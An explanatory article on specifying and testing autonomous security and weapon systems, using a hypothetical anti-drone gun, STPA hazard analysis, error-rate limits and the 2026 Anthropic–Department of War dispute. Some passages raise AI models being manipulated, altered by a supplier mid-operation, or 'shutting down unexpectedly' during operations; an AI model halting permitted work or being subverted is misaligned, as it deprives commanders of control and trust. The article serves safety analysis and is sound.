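# Specifying and testing autonomous security AI before it is used where failure kills

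## What an autonomous security system is, and what testing one involves

An autonomous security system is a machine or program that, once a person activates it, selects threats and acts against them without a person approving each action. It may carry a weapon or work entirely inside computer networks. Armed forces have used simple versions, such as missile interceptors, for decades. Machine learning has since enabled these systems to recognise and do more things, but has also made their behaviour harder to predict. Testing such a system means gathering evidence, before anyone relies on it, that it will act against the right things and leave everything else alone.

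### Definitions of autonomy in weapons

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The classification depends on who selects the target, so a weapon that selects its own is autonomous even if an operator watches and can stop the attack. The department calls such a weapon operator-supervised.

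A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a given model. The same gun is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator orders it to shoot down a particular drone, and autonomous when the operator orders it to shoot down any small drone within two kilometres.

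Governments and scholars have argued over this definition for more than a decade. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view", shared by the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, among others. Lundgren and Wood object mainly that it is too broad, since it covers even landmines. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, report the same objection about naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They would reserve extra oversight for systems that cannot work without machine learning and that contribute to decisions about lethal force.

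Other definitions are too narrow. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition for that purpose. The ministry has since softened the wording. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that resembles the American one but also requires that the system be able to engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this definition also too broad, because debris from a target hit in the air can kill people on the ground.

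The broad definition is more useful for testing because it picks out the feature that makes the tests so important, which is that nobody checks the choice of target before the shot. Some writers narrow the definition to systems that learn during use. Lundgren and Wood point out that such a weapon could almost certainly not go through the checks that armed forces require, because it might alter its own program after the tests.

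### Three families

Armed physical systems are the oldest kind of autonomous security system. An early example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the late 1980s. It is a drone that flies over an area until it finds a radar transmitter, then crashes into it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider it fairly predictable because its tracking function is simple.

Autonomous cyber defence works inside computer networks, where the threat is an intruder or hostile code and the response might be to disconnect an infected machine. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The project appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the US government. Glasswing is a borderline example,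 because helping to secure critical software is a more modest task than acting against an intruder without anyone's approval. A fully autonomous system can also cause physical harm, for example by wrongly isolating a hospital's servers.

The third family consists of agents used in command and control, the work of directing forces. An agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that carries out tasks over many steps. The American company Scale AI has demonstrated Defense Llama, a language model for military users. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list its uses as command, targeting and synthesizing reports. Such a system may only advise, but it belongs here because advice can shape a lethal decision, and because letting the system carry out what it recommends may require only a change of software permissions. Agents also raise testing problems that guns do not.

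American policy fits the first family best. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. The Department of Defense's manual for test teams, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers only systems that act physically in the world and excludes decision aids that do not.

### The vocabulary of testing

A lift door can illustrate the terms. Its *specification* is the full statement of what the door must do, may do and must never do, and under which conditions. For example, the door must close a few seconds after the last passenger enters, must reopen if something blocks the light beam across the doorway, and must never press on anything with more than a stated force. Each of these statements is a *requirement* if it is worded so that a test or a proof can show whether the door meets it. "The door shall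 be safe" is too vague to be a requirement. The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions under which the specification applies, such as a range of temperatures and a maximum load.

*Verification* means checking that the door meets its specification. An engineer can put a gauge in the gap and measure the force. Sometimes a calculation is better. If the motor is too weak to exceed the limit, the requirement holds for every passenger, including those nobody thought to test.

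*Validation* means checking whether the specification and the door serve their purpose in real conditions. Suppose a passenger steps into the lift while their dog, on a thin lead, stays on the landing. The lead is too thin to block the beam, so the door closes and the lift departs. This may kill the dog even though the door has met every requirement. More measurements against the same specification would not have exposed the problem, because the mistake was in the specification.

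*Test and evaluation* means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria. For the door, engineers might place objects of known sizes in its way 500 times, count how often it fails to reopen, and compare the count with a limit they set beforehand. *Fielding* comes afterward and means putting the system into operational use. The US definition includes prototypes, so a weapon's first real mission counts as fielding even if the weapon is called experimental.

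These terms are much harder to apply to an autonomous weapon than to a lift. With an ordinary gun, testers can test the gun while instructors train the gunner, whose judgement covers whatever the specification left out. Without a gunner, the system under test has to supply that judgement, so somebody has to specify it. The first difficulty listed in the Department of Defense's guidebook is that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or impossible to test. The guidebook later lists the "black box" component, whose inner workings testers cannot follow and whose performance in an untested scenario is therefore unknown.

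### A gun beside a flight path

Suppose a gun guards an air base against small drones. The base lies beside a civil flight path. A *track* is one object that the system has detected and is following. The gun's sensors produce 200 harmless tracks a day, or 73,000 a year, from airliners, light aircraft and birds. Once an officer has activated the gun, it selects targets and fires without further approval. A *wrongful engagement* is an attack on something the gun was not permitted to attack. The authority responsible for the gun will tolerate one per 100 years of operation at one site.

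This gun is hypothetical, but related weapons exist. One is LOCUST, an anti-drone laser weapon that the American company BlueHalo had demonstrated by 2024. The US term "unintended engagement" is somewhat broader than wrongful engagement, because it also covers unacceptable damage to bystanders when the weapon hits the right target.

The limit is strict by the standards of most software. If a program classified 99.9 per cent of harmless tracks correctly and the gun fired at the rest, it would attack 73 harmless tracks every year. The gun's makers also cannot release it and fix faults as users report them, as most software companies do, because the first fault reported might be an attack on an airliner. They need evidence that the system meets the limit before it is used. According to the guidebook, when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the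 user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

People who want to attack an air base will study the gun that defends it. They may fly their drones along the airliners' approach, wait for fog, or build a drone that looks like a bird on radar. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires tests to give confidence that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". That standard is demanding because test results are a good guide to future performance only while conditions resemble those of the test, and attackers will try to change those conditions.

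Copying a program to many guns makes each flaw worse, because they will all make the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas if one human gunner mistakes a glider for a drone, the gunner at the next base may well identify it correctly. An attacker who discovers a trick that works at one base can also use it at every other. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how quickly AI performance can drop outside its training conditions, even after changes a person would consider irrelevant. They give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Field tests in one climate may miss a fault that then appears at every base in a different climate.

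A gun that never fired would meet its limit, but drones would get through and people on the base would die. The Department of Defense's directive rules this out by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A lift door can safely stay open when its sensors give an unclear reading, but the gun has no safe default. Its designers face two kinds of fatal error, firing at the wrong target and failing to fire at a drone, and a change that reduces one will often increase the other.

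### The dispute between Anthropic and the War Department

In 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether today's AI is fit for such work. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's restrictions on military users included bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told the company to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

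Its chief executive explained why on 26 February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. His objection on weapons was therefore about the state of the technology, and better evidence could in principle remove it. Amodei did not say what evidence would be enough, or name a failure rate that Anthropic would accept.

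The department's leaders focused mainly on who should decide. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wrote the next day that the department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, the law limits what a weapon may do, commanders under an elected president work within those limits, and a supplier's terms of service should not add to them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, added in a memorandum of 2 March that AI models are open to manipulation and that a hostile supplier might disable or alter one during an operation. In these arguments, neither man claimed that Claude could safely run a weapon. Allowing "any lawful use" leaves that judgement to the department, which has its own review and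 testing duties under Directive 3000.09.

In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or subvert military systems. The courts have split over the designations. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. Anthropic had also shown, without rebuttal, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

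A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important military operations to fail. To a commander, such a shutdown is like a gun that will not fire. The two rulings concern the Secretary's powers and motives, and do not settle how reliable an AI system must be before it may choose targets.

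Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The department has not waited for the outcome to move its classified AI work to other models, and Vincent (2026) reported in September that it was about to finish, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

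## Turning a mission and a harm limit into testable requirements

Amodei named no failure rate at which Anthropic would accept a fully autonomous weapon, but the authority responsible for the drone gun has set a limit of one wrongful engagement per 100 years at one site. Engineers cannot build a gun from that limit alone, because it doesn't specify what the gun may shoot at, in what weather, how fast it must stop when an officer orders it to, or how many drones it may let through. Someone has to settle these requirements before the first test. Mistakes in them are hard to catch later, because testers judge the gun against those same requirements.

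### Purpose and losses

The work starts with a sentence stating the purpose. For the gun, it might be, "Keep small hostile drones from harming the base and the people on it, without endangering anyone else on the ground or in the air." The sentence doesn't mention a gun because jamming the drones' radio links might serve the purpose better.

From there the engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed to find hazards. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends it. Older methods divide a machine into parts, estimate how often each part will fail and combine the estimates. STPA also looks for accidents in which every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft ahead, as the test plan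 required, and fired a dummy missile. The people running the test did not know that the weapons software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile instead.

STPA begins with a list of losses, which are outcomes that any stakeholder would find unacceptable. For the gun, the list might contain deaths or injuries among people in aircraft or outside the base, deaths or injuries on the base, destroyed aircraft or equipment, and a base that cannot operate. Airline passengers are stakeholders even though nobody consulted them about the gun.

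The choice of losses determines what the analysis can find. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains how the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA on the American missile defence system. It illustrates the method with a fictional interceptor and a single hazard, inadvertent launch. The interceptor's "fire enable" command lets the launch station accept firing orders. If the command never arrives, no missile takes off, so the paper counts the omission as a possible problem for the mission but not as a contribution to the hazard. That is correct for the chosen hazard, but an analysis of the drone gun limited to inadvertent firing would find no hazard in a gun that never fired. Failure to fire counts as a hazard only if the losses include deaths on the base.

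### Hazards and unsafe control actions

A hazard, in STPA, is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are as bad as they could be. It has to be something the designers can influence. Nobody at the base controls where a lost pilot flies, but the designers do control where the gun points. Three hazards cover most of the gun's losses:

- The gun fires at an object it is not permitted to attack.
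- The gun's rounds come down outside the ground cleared for them.
- A hostile drone reaches the base.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to avoid words such as "unsafe", "accidental" and "unintended" when describing hazards, because they don't specify which condition is dangerous. By this standard, "inadvertent launch" and the Pentagon's "unintended engagement" are both poorly worded. A tester can look up whether the gun had permission to attack a given object, but judging whether the attack was intended requires knowing what somebody had in mind.

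Inverting a hazard produces a constraint, such as "the gun must fire only at objects it is permitted to attack". This step is easy, but the constraint may still need a lot of work before it can be tested. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI models and derives the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed a model's actual capabilities at all times. Nobody could test this without first deciding how to measure safeguards and capabilities on the same scale.

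The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. At the base, an officer activates the gun and can order it to stop, a fire-control computer aims and fires it, and sensors report tracks to the computer. Civil air traffic controllers direct airliners through the same airspace but have no authority over the gun. The diagram prompts the analysts to ask who tells the gun's crew when an airliner leaves its usual path.

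In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection, with the Pentagon's permission, used an anti-drone laser against what it took for a drug cartel's drone, according to an NPR report carried by WRVO (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, and reopened it within hours. The German broadcaster DW, citing anonymous officials, reported that the FAA feared for air traffic and that the Army had gone ahead without its approval, shortly before a planned meeting on the issue. People chose the target, but the poor coordination between agencies would have been just as dangerous with an autonomous laser.

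Every controller in the diagram, human or machine, acts on a process model, its internal picture of the situation. Accidents often follow when that picture is wrong. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) analyses the accident with a method related to STPA.

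The next step is to ask how each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. STPA calls such a case an unsafe control action. The command may be missing when it is needed, given when it should not be, badly timed, or of the wrong duration. The table applies these four cases to the gun's command to fire, with limits that the authority might set. A site-year is one year of operation at one site.

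| How the command goes wrong | Example at the drone gun | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A hostile drone approaches with a clear line of fire, and the gun does not fire | 5 in 100 hostile drones, including those missed because the gun fired too late or stopped too soon |
| Wrong target | The gun classifies a bird or a light aircraft as a drone and fires | 7 per 1,000 site-years |
| Wrong direction | The gun fires at a drone so low that the rounds land on a public road | None, since the designers can stop the barrel from pointing there |
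| Too early | The gun fires before it has finished identifying a track, which proves harmless | 1 per 1,000 site-years |
| Too long | The gun is still firing after an abort order when a harmless aircraft crosses its aim | 2 per 1,000 site-years |

Leveson and Thomas state that these categories of ways to go wrong are provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook a specific situation, such as one involving parachutists. The Department of Defense warns that the quality of results can vary widely with the skill of the people involved.

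Some evidence suggests that the effort is worthwhile. The department's guidebook describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had gone through the mandatory safety reviews. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two engineers at Google, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Both cases suggest that ordinary reviews miss a good deal, but neither shows that STPA outperforms another method given the same people and time. Leveson and Thomas report that it has done so in every comparison, but they are promoting their own method. STPA can also produce more requirements than engineers can easily handle. *A Scalable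 Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that analyzing something as complex as helicopter operations can produce a few thousand, with little guidance on which matter most.

### Deriving the error rate

STPA does not produce probabilities, so any numerical requirement has to come from the harm limit. The authority tolerates one wrongful engagement in 100 years at one site. At 73,000 harmless tracks a year, the gun will encounter 7.3 million in that time, so it may fire at no more than 1 in 7.3 million harmless tracks, or about 1.4 in 10 million.

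This limit applies to the whole gun. The table assigns only seven of every ten permitted wrongful engagements to mistaken identification, because the others may come from firing too early or too long. The software that identifies tracks must therefore meet a stricter limit of about 1 error in 10.4 million.

If the armed forces install the gun at 100 similar sites, a limit of one wrongful engagement per gun per 100 years permits an average of one a year across all sites. If errors occur independently and at a constant rate, a single base that runs its gun for 20 years has an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrongful engagement, and 100 bases have a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. Guns that share a program will not err independently, so several incidents may come close together. An authority that wants no more than one wrongful engagement per century across all 100 sites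 has to require no more than 1 error in 730 million tracks.

The limit also treats an attack on a gull the same as an attack on an airliner. A sensible authority would add a separate, much lower limit for crewed aircraft, perhaps one attack per 10,000 site-years. If 60 of the 200 daily tracks are crewed aircraft, that allows one attack per 219 million crewed-aircraft tracks. Showing that a gun meets this limit may take more trials than anyone can run.

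Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities make sense for parts that wear out or break at random, but not for software, which does not fail at random. They mention airliner batteries whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. They are right that a program given the same input will normally make the same mistake every time. But the gun's input varies from track to track, so we can reasonably ask how often the traffic over one base will include a track that the program gets wrong. The answer depends on both the program and the traffic. If a new landfill attracts gulls and doubles the number of harmless tracks, an unchanged gun with the same error rate per track will average one wrongful engagement every 50 years instead of every 100, and more if the gulls are harder to recognise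 than the old traffic. A requirement that gives a rate must therefore also give the conditions in which the rate applies.

### Fixing the operating envelope

Those conditions are the operating envelope. For the gun it might include:

- drones between 250 grams and 25 kilograms, no more than eight at once, within two kilometres and below 300 metres
- visibility of at least one kilometre and wind of up to 15 metres per second
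- between 150 and 250 harmless tracks a day, in roughly the mix of aircraft and birds that the base recorded over the previous year
- no more than 12 hours of operation before an officer reviews the situation and activates the gun again.

The time limit is easy to forget because a gun can run without rest. But an officer who activates it on Friday evening has Friday's traffic in mind, and there may be an air show on Sunday. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) list the duration and geographic extent of a mission as one of 13 groups of risks that people should consider before they hand decisions to a machine. They collected 4,641 concerns from nearly 200 documents, some by supporters of autonomous weapons and some by opponents, and reduced them to 565 questions. Each question can become a requirement. For example, "Could the situation change while the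 gun is active?" might become "The gun shall stop selecting targets 12 hours after activation." The list is mainly useful for checking whether a specification has left anything out, since Stumborg and his colleagues chose not to rank the questions by importance.

A narrow operating envelope makes testing cheaper, but the base also needs protection on foggy days, and attackers can choose to attack in fog. The Department of Defense cautions in its guidebook that restricting the operating conditions to make requirements easier to write may leave those requirements inadequate. The specification must also cover what happens at the edge of the envelope. For example, it could require the gun to hold fire and alert the officer within two seconds when visibility falls below one kilometre. This works for visibility because an instrument can measure it, but no instrument can detect that a drone is of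 a kind nobody has seen before.

### Two requirements in temporal logic

English sentences are often ambiguous about time. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a set time, and a computer can check such statements against a recording of a test. In the formulas below, G means "at every moment", → means "only if" when read from left to right, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The firing rule is:

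`G ( fire → in_zone ∧ confirmed_drone ∧ ¬crewed_aircraft_near )`

In words, at every moment the gun fires only if the target is in the zone, is confirmed as a drone, and no crewed aircraft is near. The abort rule uses F≤0.5s, which means "at some moment within the next half second":

`G ( abort → F≤0.5s ¬firing )`

In words, whenever the officer gives an abort order, there is a moment within half a second at which the gun is not firing. That was supposed to mean that the gun stops. But a gun that pauses for a hundredth of a second between rounds satisfies the formula while it goes on shooting. Requiring it never to fire again would be too strict, because the base will need it the next day. A better version adds W, which means that the condition before it holds until the condition after it becomes true, or for ever if it never does:

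`G ( abort → F≤0.5s ( ¬firing W reactivated ) )`

The gun must now stop firing within half a second and not fire again until an officer reactivates it. The rule must still define when the half second begins. If it begins when the officer presses the button, any delay in the cable counts toward the limit. If it begins when the gun receives the order, the cable could add several seconds and the gun would still pass. A pass criterion might then read: "Testers give 1,000 abort orders during live bursts, and each time the last round leaves the barrel within half a second of the button press." A gun that fires 50 rounds a second could still fire up to 25 rounds after the button press and pass.

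A deeper ambiguity in the firing rule is whether "confirmed as a drone" refers to the gun's data or to the object in the sky. If it refers to the data, engineers can require that the gun never break the rule and can check the software for violations, but a gun that confirms a glider as a drone and shoots it down will still have complied with the rule. If it refers to the object, the rule forbids exactly what the authority wants to prevent, but no gun will satisfy it every time because no sensor is perfect. The specification therefore needs both a strict rule about what the gun does with its data and a limit, 1 in 7.3 million, on how often the gun may fire at a harmless object.

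Missing data need their own rule. In a train-door example, *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives the controller's model of the train's motion three possible values: stopped, moving and unknown. Without an "unknown" value for nearby aircraft, a designer might let the gun treat an empty radar screen as proof that no aircraft is near, even when the screen is empty because the radar has lost power.

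### How requirements fail

Precise logic does not make a requirement safe if one of its terms is badly defined. In the worked example by Pereira and colleagues, the fictional interceptor's computer may send "fire enable" only if an operator has entered a "weapons free" command and the system has at least one active track. The operators choose which events make a track inactive, such as a confirmed intercept or a period without radar contact. If they deselect every option, no track ever becomes inactive. An operator who then entered "weapons free" by mistake would immediately enable firing with no threat in the sky, even though every component had worked as intended.

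The Department of Defense guidebook gives a more everyday example, in which a team wants a robot arm to avoid objects while it grasps a tool. If the engineers write that the arm shall not contact objects and shall grasp the tool, the requirements contradict each other, because the tool is an object. Listing the objects to avoid doesn't solve the problem, because the list omits anything new that is later placed on the bench. Some teams respond by deleting every requirement that looks untestable, which leaves the designer with almost no guidance.

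Requirements for the gun can go wrong in the same ways. "The gun shall not fire at aircraft" is too broad because drones are aircraft, so it would contradict any requirement to fire at them. A list of forbidden aircraft types is too narrow because it will omit some, such as a home-built glider. "The gun shall treat doubtful tracks with due caution" is subjective, and two testers watching the same test could disagree about whether the gun passed. Directive 3000.09 has a similarly subjective requirement, that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that someone will have to turn this into a testable hypothesis, but does not offer one.

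The companion volume advises against requirements that compare a system with people, such as "detects targets as well as humans". This could mean the average human or the best one, and performance on a good day or over a whole month. Human results also vary a great deal, so the standard would change with the choice of gunners. The same volume asks test teams to check that a requirement is feasible to test as well as testable in principle. A limit of 1 in 219 million is testable in principle, but testing it may well be infeasible.

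The remedies in the September guidebook are mostly good writing habits. Requirement writers should describe what the system must achieve and leave the method to the designer, unless the method itself matters. They should ask for the minimum capability needed, set measurable goals, state which decisions belong to the machine and which operating conditions they have assumed, and check the requirements for contradictions. An ontology, or shared set of defined terms, would keep the meaning of a word such as "aircraft" consistent throughout the document. The guidebook also recommends involving people who know how to test autonomous behaviour before the requirements are finished.

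These habits would catch the contradiction about aircraft, but they help much less with situations that nobody has imagined. The guidebook calls complete knowledge of those in advance "effectively impossible". A human gunner would know without being told to spare a drone that the base's own fire brigade had just launched over a burning hangar, but an autonomous gun needs that rule in its specification. The guidebook therefore also advises leaving room to change requirements, which is sensible, although results obtained under the old wording may not count under the new one.

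### The oracle problem

Scoring a test requires knowing the right answer. Software engineers call the source of that answer an oracle, and they call the lack of one in many situations the oracle problem. Testers know what each track is when they fly their own drones at the gun, but often don't when they replay a year of recorded traffic. A faint track that crossed the zone at dusk and vanished may have been a bird or a drone, and nobody can go back and check. The target of the laser shot in February, which officials had taken for a cartel's drone, was apparently a party balloon.

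Experts can label the recordings, but the gun's limit is so strict that even rare labeling errors would undermine the test. If the experts mislabel only 1 track in 10,000, the labels for 7.3 million tracks will contain 730 mistakes, while the gun is allowed only one. Most of the gun's apparent errors could then be labeling errors. A gun trained on similar labels could also repeat the experts' mistakes, and the test would count them as successes.

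In other cases everyone knows the facts but not the right decision. For example, a drone is heading for the fuel store while a paraglider drifts 300 metres behind it. Officers who agree on every detail may still disagree about whether to fire, and the law of war settles only some of these disputes. How engineers train the gun also matters. Supervised learning trains a model on labelled examples, so each input has a known correct output, as the Department of Defense explains in the companion volume. Reinforcement learning trains a model to make a sequence of choices towards a goal, without providing a correct answer for each choice.

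Testers can solve part of the problem by comparing the gun's decisions on related scenes. If they mirror a recorded scene from left to right, or add a distant bird to it, the decision about the original track should stay the same. If it changes, they have found a fault without needing to know which decision was right. This method won't catch a gun that is consistently wrong.

When a question can't be answered, the authority can also set a rule that testers can check. It might require the gun to hold fire whenever two of its sensors identify a track differently. However, that rule gives attackers a reason to build drones that cause such conflicts.

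### Meeting the requirements and missing the purpose

Airliners slow down after landing with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forward. Using them in flight is dangerous, so designers wrote software that blocks them until sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. In two accidents, the software met its requirements but kept the reversers locked after touchdown. Leveson and Thomas describe one on a very wet runway, where the wheels slid on the water and did not spin as the software required. The aircraft overran the runway and struck a small hill. The other accident followed a gentle touchdown in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and increased engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

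Like the rule for the reversers, the firing rule permits a dangerous action only if certain signals are present, and those signals are stand-ins for what the designers care about. An attacker could broadcast a false radio signal like those airliners use to report their position. The gun would then register a crewed aircraft nearby and hold its fire, as the rule requires, while the drones fly in. Real air traffic can also leave the base unprotected. If a crewed aircraft is nearby for ten minutes of every hour, the base has no protection for a sixth of the time, even though the gun meets every requirement.

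A gun that never fires satisfies the firing rule, the abort rule and the harm limit. The specification therefore needs a requirement that such a gun would fail, for example that it stop at least 95 per cent of hostile drones before they come within 500 metres of the base's buildings. Attackers can get around a percentage by sending 19 cheap drones as bait and one with explosives. If the gun stops only the bait, it meets the requirement, but the base can still lose its fuel store. A better requirement would judge each attack as a whole, for example that the gun stop every drone in at least 90 of 100 staged attacks by groups of up to eight.

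A gun that shot at everything might meet the mission requirement but would fail the limit on wrongful engagements. A gun has to meet both the requirement and the limit with the same software and settings. Otherwise, a manufacturer could pass one test with a cautious configuration and the other with an aggressive one. If no setting passes both tests, the authority can buy better sensors, restrict the conditions in which the gun operates, accept more risk to the base or to the airliners, or decide not to deploy the gun.

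## Which legal judgments can be written as rules

The firing rule allows the gun to attack a confirmed drone in its zone, but that drone may belong to a photographer who has lost control of it. Somebody has to decide whether shooting it down would be a wrongful engagement. In war, that depends largely on international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, which places three main duties on anyone who attacks.

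### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Some objects, such as missiles, are military objectives by nature, while others, such as a barn full of ammunition, become so through use.

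*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. No treaty gives a number for "excessive". Because the rule concerns expectations, testers can't score proportionality by counting simulated casualties, since a lawful attack can kill more civilians than anyone foresaw and a reckless one can happen to kill nobody.

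*Precaution* means doing what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing the least harmful weapon and moment, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Parts of this duty make good requirements. For example, a tester can measure whether the gun stops when a light aircraft appears. But the word "feasible" is as hard to test as the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

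### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology are generally credited with the first working program that reasons explicitly about ethics, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). Their "ethical governor", published in 2009, sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. When the software proposes a lethal attack, the governor turns the sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders, and a list of obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation does.

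If the attack has not been ruled out, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm. A table limits the harm allowed according to the target's military necessity. It rates necessity from 1 to 5 and harm to civilians as none, low, medium or high. For a target rated 2, it allows at most low harm.

Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated armed drone. When the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The drone then found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed this attack, choosing a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

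A tester could run thousands of such scenes and confirm that the governor follows its table. But whoever set the table's values made the hard legal judgment that a convoy of that importance was worth the lives in a taxi. Arkin's team called those values purely hypothetical, and also assumed that the robot could tell soldiers from civilians. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that this classification has to come before any coded rule, and that even people find it very hard when fighters wear no uniforms.

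Arkin later adapted the design to monitor conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Department of Defense would use the military version.

### The law as formulas

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, went through the steps by which commanders plan an attack and wrote the legal test at each step as a formula. Their test for proportionality is:

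`IH / MA ≤ p`

IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA is the expected military advantage, and p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. Once a computer has these three numbers, it can instantly check whether the harm is excessive. The law doesn't specify p, and Kwik and colleagues concede that IH and MA are complex to quantify. They wanted to show that the task is possible from a programming perspective, and don't claim that anyone could build the parts that would estimate the values.

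Even a plausible formula can distort the law. To minimise harm, one proposed formula has the machine choose the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, because commanders need not accept a precaution that would sacrifice too much of the advantage. Suppose one option would harm one civilian for an advantage of 10, and another three civilians for an advantage of 40. The formula picks the second, since 3/40 is less than 1/10, although a commander might well consider the first good enough.

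Their most useful observation for a specification is that the legal tests involving civilian harm do not apply when no civilians are at risk. A weapon that is bad at telling military from civilian objects may still be lawful if it operates only where there are no civilian objects, such as in some places underwater.

### Measuring ethical difficulty

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has sought a way to measure how autonomous weapons handle ethical problems, rather than a way to build ethical judgment into them. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited bids for benchmarks that would score both how ethically difficult a situation is and how well a weapon handles it. By the end of the first of two 12-month phases, a benchmark had to assess 80 per cent of the situations put to it and give the same score to slight variations of a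 situation 68 per cent of the time. Both targets rose to 95 per cent in the second phase.

DARPA awarded seven contracts. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in the announcement (DARPA, 2024). One contractor, the software company Kitware, reported receiving $3.9 million (Kitware, 2024).

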